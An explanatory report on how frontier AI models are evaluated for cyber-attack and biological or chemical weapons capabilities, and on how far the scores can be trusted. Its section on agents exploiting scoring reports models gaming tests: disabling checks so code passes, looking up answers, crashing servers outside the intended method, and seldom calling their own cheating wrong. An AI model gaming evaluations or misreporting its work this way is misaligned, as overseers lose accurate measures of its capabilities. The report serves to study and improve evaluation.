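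UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, twice the largest budget it used for Mythos Preview's capture-the-flag tasks. It reported in mid-2026 that no model it had tested could complete one of them, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions.

A full run costs much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. UK AISI put the cost of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as either Claude model. Irregular has proposed a better way to compare attackers' costs, which is to divide the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. At $85 a run and a 30% success rate, for example, each completed attack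 would cost about $280.

### Results from April to July 2026

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the test.

Much of that gap came from Mythos Preview's three complete runs. If ten runs averaged 22 steps and three of them reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which isn't far beyond Opus 4.6. A model that stopped near step 22 every time would have the same average but would worry a network's owner much less.

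GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result as 2 completions in 10 attempts, and by mid-May AISI gave the figure as 3 in 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that both models averaged around 22 steps.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI pointed out that capabilities can jump without a new model release. This is a problem for any review system that tests a model only once, shortly before launch.

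The most detailed range results since then appear to be AISI's July 2026 findings on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic printed in full in the model's system card. AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, which completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Cooling Tower, which AISI now scored by five flags, Opus 5 captured at most three. Only Mythos Preview had completed that range, and Anthropic's later model, Mythos 5, completed fewer steps there on average than Mythos Preview. More generally, AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

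Open-weight models have also begun to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 attempts in July and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two centres concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview after 3 successes and about Opus 5 after 8. Because one success is enough to call a model "capable" of an attack, the word does not indicate how often the attack works.

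### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, and the results could easily have come out differently by luck. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit what the evaluators saw. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. With a success rate of p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula works badly here. It would give a model that failed all ten attempts an interval of zero width, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed.

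| Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts at The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | about 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 |
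| Claude Opus 5, early versions | July | 8 of 10 | 49–94% | – |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, so a success rate of 45%, for instance, would fit both results. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The counts on The Last Ones suggest an improvement but don't establish one.

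The newer version finished Cooling Tower three times, which the first version never did. AISI also described the newer version's cyber results as stronger overall. The newer version is therefore probably better at cyber-attacks, but how much better is very uncertain.

The evidence of progress is stronger when the comparison covers more models. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had run six recent models on The Last Ones for a combined 40 attempts at the full budget, and none had reached the end. If all 50 attempts, including Mythos Preview's ten, had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all three completions would be Mythos Preview's would be about 0.6%. The same calculation using only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts, gives about 11%.

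Progress between April and July also looks real. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together finished 6 of 20 attempts, while the newer version of Mythos Preview and Opus 5 finished 14 of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the certainty, because the comparison uses models already known to have done well. The average number of steps also rose, from 22 for the best model in April to 28.5 for the leading American models in July.

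These calculations don't account for the biggest source of uncertainty, which is that all the attempts took place on the same network. A thousand more runs on The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate there very precisely, but they couldn't show how it would do on a network with a different layout and different security flaws. Testing on more ranges would help reduce this uncertainty.

*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to make more ranges, using AI agents to join existing test environments, each with a single vulnerability, into networks that an attacker must cross in stages. The researchers made 1,148 range instances from 287 different chains of attack. The frontier models they tested were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. AISI found a similar pattern, with most models stalling partway, but cautions that the step counts don't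 show why. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

### How fast the scores are rising

AISI tracks the speed of progress by measuring models' time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with 80% reliability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

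In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it didn't know whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

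The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The two sets of tasks could share a flaw, but the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's choice of cyber tasks produced the trend.

At the top end, the individual estimates are weaker than the trend because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have completed those under timed conditions. Across the whole suite, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even with the small token budget, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When models score this high, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can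 no longer distinguish between them.

UK AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because without it, models succeed too often for a horizon to be estimated. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but it also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if it grew 60% faster. AISI estimated a 14-hour horizon at the larger budget, but its longest task in May took 12 hours, so the estimate seems to extend beyond any task the models had attempted.

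Results differ between token budgets partly because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. As models improve, they become capable of more tasks that need more tokens than the limit allows, so the measured trend falls further behind their actual capabilities.

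### Defended networks

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. It has no defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and little security software. The network is small, and its designers made sure there is a path to the end, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. The test is also harder than a real attack in some ways, because the model works alone within a fixed budget, while a criminal could spend more and step in when the model got stuck.

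Doing Life, AISI's newer range, removes some of the advantages. It resembles The Last Ones, but AISI put antivirus software on every machine, switched off outdated protocols and required cryptographic signatures on network traffic so that an intruder could not alter it on the way. No model had completed it by July 2026. In their best attempts, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. AISI took these results as further evidence that models can cross a small network with basic protections. However, the range only recorded detections of the attack, and nobody responded to them.

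The lack of active defenders is probably the largest remaining gap between AISI's ranges and a well-run company network. A security team that notices an intruder at step 5 can disconnect the machine and change the passwords, which may make steps 6 to 32 impossible. A model whose attacks are easy to detect could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones but fail almost at once against such a team. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. RAND, a research organisation, also recommended including active defenders in cyber evaluations in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

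Some tests outside government already include defences. CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark from Irregular, has scenarios based on real incidents. They include simulated employees with varying security awareness and monitoring that reacts to the attacker. On a subset of nine challenges, Anthropic reported success rates of 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. AISI had found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally good at attacking small, weakly secured networks, so CyScenarioBench's harder conditions may reveal differences between models that The Last Ones doesn't. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the average on CyScenarioBench from 27% to 59%. Such defences lower success rates, but models are quickly getting better at overcoming them too.

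*AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives more detail on how models fail. It tests them on 15 real web applications and eight company-like networks, with 156 internal machines in all. The models completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required moving deeper into a network. But they were inconsistent between runs, overlooked less visible ways in, and left traces that a defender could notice. Some also accessed honeypots, decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any contact reveals an intruder. The Last Ones does not penalize mistakes like these.

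Evaluators could also use AI agents as defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a set-up in which one AI agent attacks a network while others defend it, and the attacker starts with only the address of the entry point. Such tests would more closely resemble the future officials are preparing for, in which both sides use the same models. But their results would be harder to compare over time, because a model's score would depend on the strength of its opponent.

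Models have also been tested on real software, not just on systems built for testing. In July 2026 AISI reported that its staff had spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and had found and fixed several real ones. This shows that the models' skills carry over to systems that weren't built as tests, although the staff were working with the models and had no need to avoid detection. Anthropic tested whether models could exploit flaws, as well as find them, using an older version of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. But the models started from known crashes, and the test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the protective layers that surround it in normal use.

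OpenAI makes the boldest claim about well-defended systems. It says that its GPT-6 Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across multiple such systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Irregular's tests support part of this claim. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Astra solved none at the highest level, Elite. So Astra can break into some real products that their makers believed to be secure, but these results don't show that it could stay hidden in a company's network while a security team was looking for it.

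## How do evaluators test whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons?

Evaluators rely on indirect tests because nobody could safely or lawfully make a biological or chemical weapon to see whether a model had helped. AISI can test hacking more directly by letting a model take over a simulated company network, which harms nobody. For weapons, evaluators instead put questions to the model, ask specialists to grade plans that people wrote with its help, or watch people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without it. Tests that are closer to real work give stronger evidence but take longer.

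Somebody has to do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon, so the result depends on that person's skill as well as the model's advice. In hacking, by contrast, an agent types its own commands, so a test can measure the model alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends asking what risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Evaluators therefore have to decide who the actor is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model might remove. Most of the research concerns novices, partly because the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks largely concern them too.

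### Knowledge questions

The cheapest substitute for testing this directly is a multiple-choice test. The best-known early example was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released in 2024. Experts wrote questions about hazardous knowledge, and a program scored the model's answers. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that WMDP and similar tests measure recall of facts and have little to do with how someone would misuse a model.

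Many of the older questions have also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, the method CAISI uses to combine scores, to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are also thought to be more relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would therefore understate recent progress.

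AISI wrote two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 AISI reported that the best models exceeded the expert score by up to 60%.

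That 60% is relative to the experts' score. If the experts scored 38%, the best model scored about 61% and still missed almost 40% of the marks. A biologist might notice many of those mistakes, but a novice probably would not. AISI writes that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

### Troubleshooting questions

Laboratory work often goes wrong, and a person whose cells have died needs to know why. Troubleshooting questions test whether a model can help explain such failures, so they are somewhat better evidence than factual questions of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

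The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is a well-known example. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full benchmark has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107.

The score may be so low partly because the test-taker has to select every correct statement from a list. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so if only the exact set counts, a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary five-option question.

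*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists troubleshooting among the subjects in which frontier models outperform experts. But when experts score 21%, a model could score almost twice as high and still get most of the questions wrong. The comparison may also be uneven. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related benchmark, experts answered only questions in their own specialism, while models answer all of them.

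AISI's troubleshooting questions show more clearly how good the models are. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies a score of about 83%. Every frontier model AISI was testing at that time beat the experts. However, AI models graded the answers, and AISI was still working on how to check their grading.

AISI also tests models with photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria that may be contaminated, and words the questions as a novice would. These questions are closer to real use than text-only questions, because a novice may not know the technical words for what has gone wrong. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first outperformed them in mid-2025.

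### DualChem

Chemistry has had less attention than biology, and Scale AI built its DualChem benchmark to try to fill that gap. The benchmark came out of an agreement Scale signed in February 2025 with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Government officials chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop, and government experts advised Scale on the benchmark's scope and question types.

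The questions deal with ordinary laboratory chemistry and don't openly ask for help with anything harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that a typical question might ask how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

DualChem therefore tests whether models can tell useful chemistry from harmful chemistry, rather than sorting its own questions into those categories. Experts labelled example scenarios as benign or harmful, and the researchers gave models these examples and asked them to rate how serious the potential for misuse was in other scenarios. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models' ratings matched the experts' only weakly and varied a lot between cases. A model that judges this poorly will either refuse legitimate chemists or help some people who intend harm.

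The accuracy scores, about 50% on average and 67% for the best models, are weak evidence by themselves that a model could help make weapons, since a good chemistry tutor would also do well on the questions. Scale also ran a test with people, which is more direct evidence of uplift. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry answered about 32% of the questions correctly without a model and about 48% with one. The improvement is large, but Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers wanted to know how much a novice could gain, and people with chemistry degrees aren't novices. The participants with a model also did no better than the average model alone.

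Scale wants policymakers and government buyers to use the results to see how models behave when a request is ambiguous, and where safeguards fall short. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. An agency that uses DualChem will still have to decide how much help with ordinary chemistry is too much, and a strict limit would deprive legitimate chemists of a useful tool.

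### Written plans and protocols

Evaluators can also ask people to write something longer, such as a plan or a protocol (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work), and compare the results of those who had a model with those of people who had only the internet. This shows whether people can get useful information from a model and put it together.

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds, the model group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

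AISI uses a scale of 1 to 10 to score protocols that models write on their own. A score below 5 means that the protocol is missing at least one essential component. Laboratory tests of selected protocols supported these scores. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

A large study of attack planning had a more mixed result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. For the biological plans, they sought people who had completed at least one relevant college-level course but had no degree in the subject. Each participant received a scenario and planned the attack from the point of view of its invented attacker.

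Some participants used the model from the start, and others had only internet search. A third group planned with internet search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure the model's uplift both in writing a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one. Specialists graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them.

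The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as those of an expert teacher. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological attacks. Expert-level instructions add little if people can't use them or can find nearly as much elsewhere. Good answers from a model are therefore not enough to show uplift, and a study needs a comparison group.

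In an earlier study, which Gupta and colleagues also describe, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of the plans, but the study used models from summer 2023 and had too few teams to detect a moderate effect.

All of these planning studies rely on specialists' opinions of a plan rather than on the results of carrying it out. A plan may look convincing and still fail at the first practical step, or it may have a flaw that its author would notice and correct in the laboratory.

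### Laboratory trials

In a laboratory trial, people carry out harmless work that resembles the dangerous work. Few researchers have run one. Hong and colleagues note that earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer. Their own trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025, had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks.

The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

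Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI models, but no protocols or instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, but could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial had five tasks. The three central ones were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. Together, these three resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome.

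| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.76 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much advantage for the AI group if the models made no difference. On the main result, the AI group did slightly worse. It did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner, but the p-value for the difference among all participants was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The stronger result in the last row leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it is less reliable than a comparison of everyone.

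The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

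Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate calls for some caution because they chose the analysis after the trial. But people with models also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, which the trial was too small to measure well.

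Real weapons work would have been harder in several respects, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could work only during sessions, and a determined person could take longer than eight weeks.

### From a high score to real help

The models in the trial already outscored experts on biology questions, but novices who used them gained little in the laboratory. So, at least in mid-2025, it was a mistake to infer from such scores that a model would give a novice substantial practical help. Whether it is still a mistake depends on why high scores did not lead to more practical help in the trial.

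Novices can get good answers from models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people without a background in biology worked through questions and computer tasks. With models, they were about four times as accurate as people without them, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. But they often did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't making full use of the models' capabilities.

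Hands-on skill is one obstacle. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares a high score on a knowledge test to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't make someone a good driver. Both groups in the paper's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

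Researchers disagree about how long this obstacle would hold someone back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that is hard to put into words, for very different skills. They estimate that a person can learn basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. They belong to SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse, and draw on their own laboratory experience.

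The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. But more than nine in ten failed to complete all three central tasks, so basic techniques were not enough for the whole process. The students whom Jia and colleagues cite as evidence that laboratory skills are common also usually had teachers, unlike the trial participants.

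Bad advice from the models was another obstacle, and probably a bigger one than it first appeared. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, which starts with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most appeared to have failed during the lab work.

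Many of the 56 people had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% (12 out of 56) on the original count. But these 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

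Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models than from those of mid-2025, but the analysis didn't measure that uplift because it didn't test the newer models' advice in the laboratory.

AISI's internal studies point in a similar direction. AISI says that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. AISI's Trends Report gives no success rates for these studies, and people who use a model more may be more motivated, so its finding deserves less weight than a published randomised trial.

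Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks that also require software skills, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write code for a liquid-handling robot. In three laboratory checks, the robot followed scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Such a robot does only part of the work in the trial, and someone still has to buy it, load it and notice when something goes wrong.

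The evidence supports treating a high score as a reason to run a trial with people. Officials can't easily do that before a release, because an eight-week trial is longer than evaluators usually have with an unreleased model. Active Site published its results in February 2026, about six months after its trial ended, and the models had improved by then. Pre-release judgements about biology will therefore continue to rest mostly on question sets and written plans, along with trials of older models.

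Organised groups and state weapons programmes may also deserve closer attention than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that an organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information than one person working alone. A state weapons programme may gain relatively less because it already has experts, but even a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a beginner. The paper recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each kind of user, and warns against directly comparing written tests with laboratory trials.

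## How far can the scores be trusted?

A high score is usually better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, as long as it did the task the evaluators had in mind. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also have refused, reached its computing limit or met a faulty task. Anyone trying to rule out danger should therefore worry most about scores that are too low. Errors in either direction can distort a ranking of models, since they rarely affect all models equally.

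### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination happens when test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test, and it makes scores too high. It usually happens in training, because developers collect text from the internet that includes published benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect without seeing the training data, but they can look for signs of it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a check on SWE-Bench Verified, the public set of 500 software repair tasks that CAISI was still using that summer. For at least some tasks, every frontier model in the check could reproduce the original human repair or specific details of the task description. This is strong evidence that tasks had leaked, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised scores.

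The effect is easier to measure when an agent finds the answers online during the test, because evaluators can block the website and run the test again. Scale AI did this in 2025 with Hugging Face, which hosts many public benchmarks. Performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background*, part of a late-2025 report on cheating. That drop was on the roughly 3% of questions whose answers the agents had found on Hugging Face, so the overall score changed by less than half a percentage point.

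A task can also contain its own answer. NIST reports that users of SWE-Bench Verified found agents searching a project's version history, where they could find later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Evaluators can delete the history before the test, but only if they know about the problem.

Developers sometimes state in a system card that a model accidentally trained on its own test data, which Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, calls a contamination disclosure. Simula found that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave more of this information than the cards it had reviewed from OpenAI and Google. These disclosures help, but readers have to trust the developer to find the contamination and admit it.

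### NIST's unpublished test data

A more thorough remedy is to keep the test data secret. This is difficult with a closed model, because evaluators normally have to send their questions to the developer's servers. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which participants submit their models and NIST tests them in a closed-off environment on data the participants have not seen (NIST, 2026).

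Every model gets the same data and scoring. Taking part is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST publishes the results but treats the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

AITE doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. A NIST division separate from CAISI runs it. It is unclear whether frontier developers would hand over their most valuable product for a voluntary test.

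The method could still be useful for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where a leaked question does more harm. But keeping a test secret only deals with contamination and doesn't make the test more representative. NIST warns that AITE has few datasets and tasks so far, and that people shouldn't expect a model to perform similarly on new ones.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also get a high score by finding a shortcut that the evaluators overlooked. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI found when it searched the records of its own past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. This definition concerns only whether the score measures what the evaluators think it does, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or intending to deceive anyone.

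| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks so that their code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

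The first three rates are too low to matter much. On Cybench, one task out of 40 is worth 2.5 percentage points, so 0.3% is well within the noise. The 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws, matters more. If a model's real success rate were 25%, another 4.8 points from cheating would raise its score to almost 30%, and about one in six of its successes would be false. All these rates are lower bounds, because CAISI's search may have missed some cases.

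Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tasks. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI's staff read transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the results. The rates of attempted cheating therefore don't measure the error in AISI's published scores.

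Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. According to NIST, the more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no such trend on its cyber tasks, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a lot. Both results could be right, because a more capable model is more likely to find a way to cheat when a task has no honest solution, but may have less need to cheat on an ordinary task.

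The main remedy is to read the transcripts, which takes time. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI models as reviewers, giving them the intended solution to compare against, and having people check what the models flag. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, since it is easier to discard a false alarm than to find a case that nobody flagged. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because in AISI's experiments models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

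AISI says that cheating can, in the worst case, completely invalidate an evaluation, and that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a particular problem before a release, when time is short.

Evaluators can also close the loopholes in advance. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, it lets models install software but limits their browsing to approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions, and now tells models in the CVE-Bench prompt that an attempt fails if they cause the damage without using the specified flaw.

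However, rules that are too strict make the score too low. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt told models not to look up further details of a flaw. CAISI now lets them download the affected program's source code, because a human researcher would do the same. Unclear rules also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions may score lower than an equally capable one that doesn't.

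### Tidy tasks and construct validity

A score can mislead even when a model achieves it without cheating, on questions it has never seen. The test may lack construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure the ability its makers claim it measures. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. AISI's best-known cyber range, for instance, has no defenders. Benchmark tasks also tend to have a clear goal, a solution known to exist and a check that a computer can run.

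In early 2026, METR reported that it had asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-Bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. This probably overstates the gap between passing the tests and being accepted, because the agents couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would. Still, testing whether a program runs correctly after a repair doesn't measure everything a maintainer wants.

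The broadest study of the problem is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks led by the Oxford Internet Institute. The benchmarks came from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A team of 29 experts examined how each paper defined the ability it was testing, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

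"Measuring What Matters", a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, found weaknesses at every stage of benchmarking. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means using material because it is easy to get. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported differences could have been due to chance.

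One of their examples concerns the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how well it would perform with awkward numbers. Tests based on the AIME inherit this limitation unintentionally. One of the three mathematics tests that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 imitates the same competition.

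Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including that benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, examine models' errors, and argue explicitly for the test's validity.

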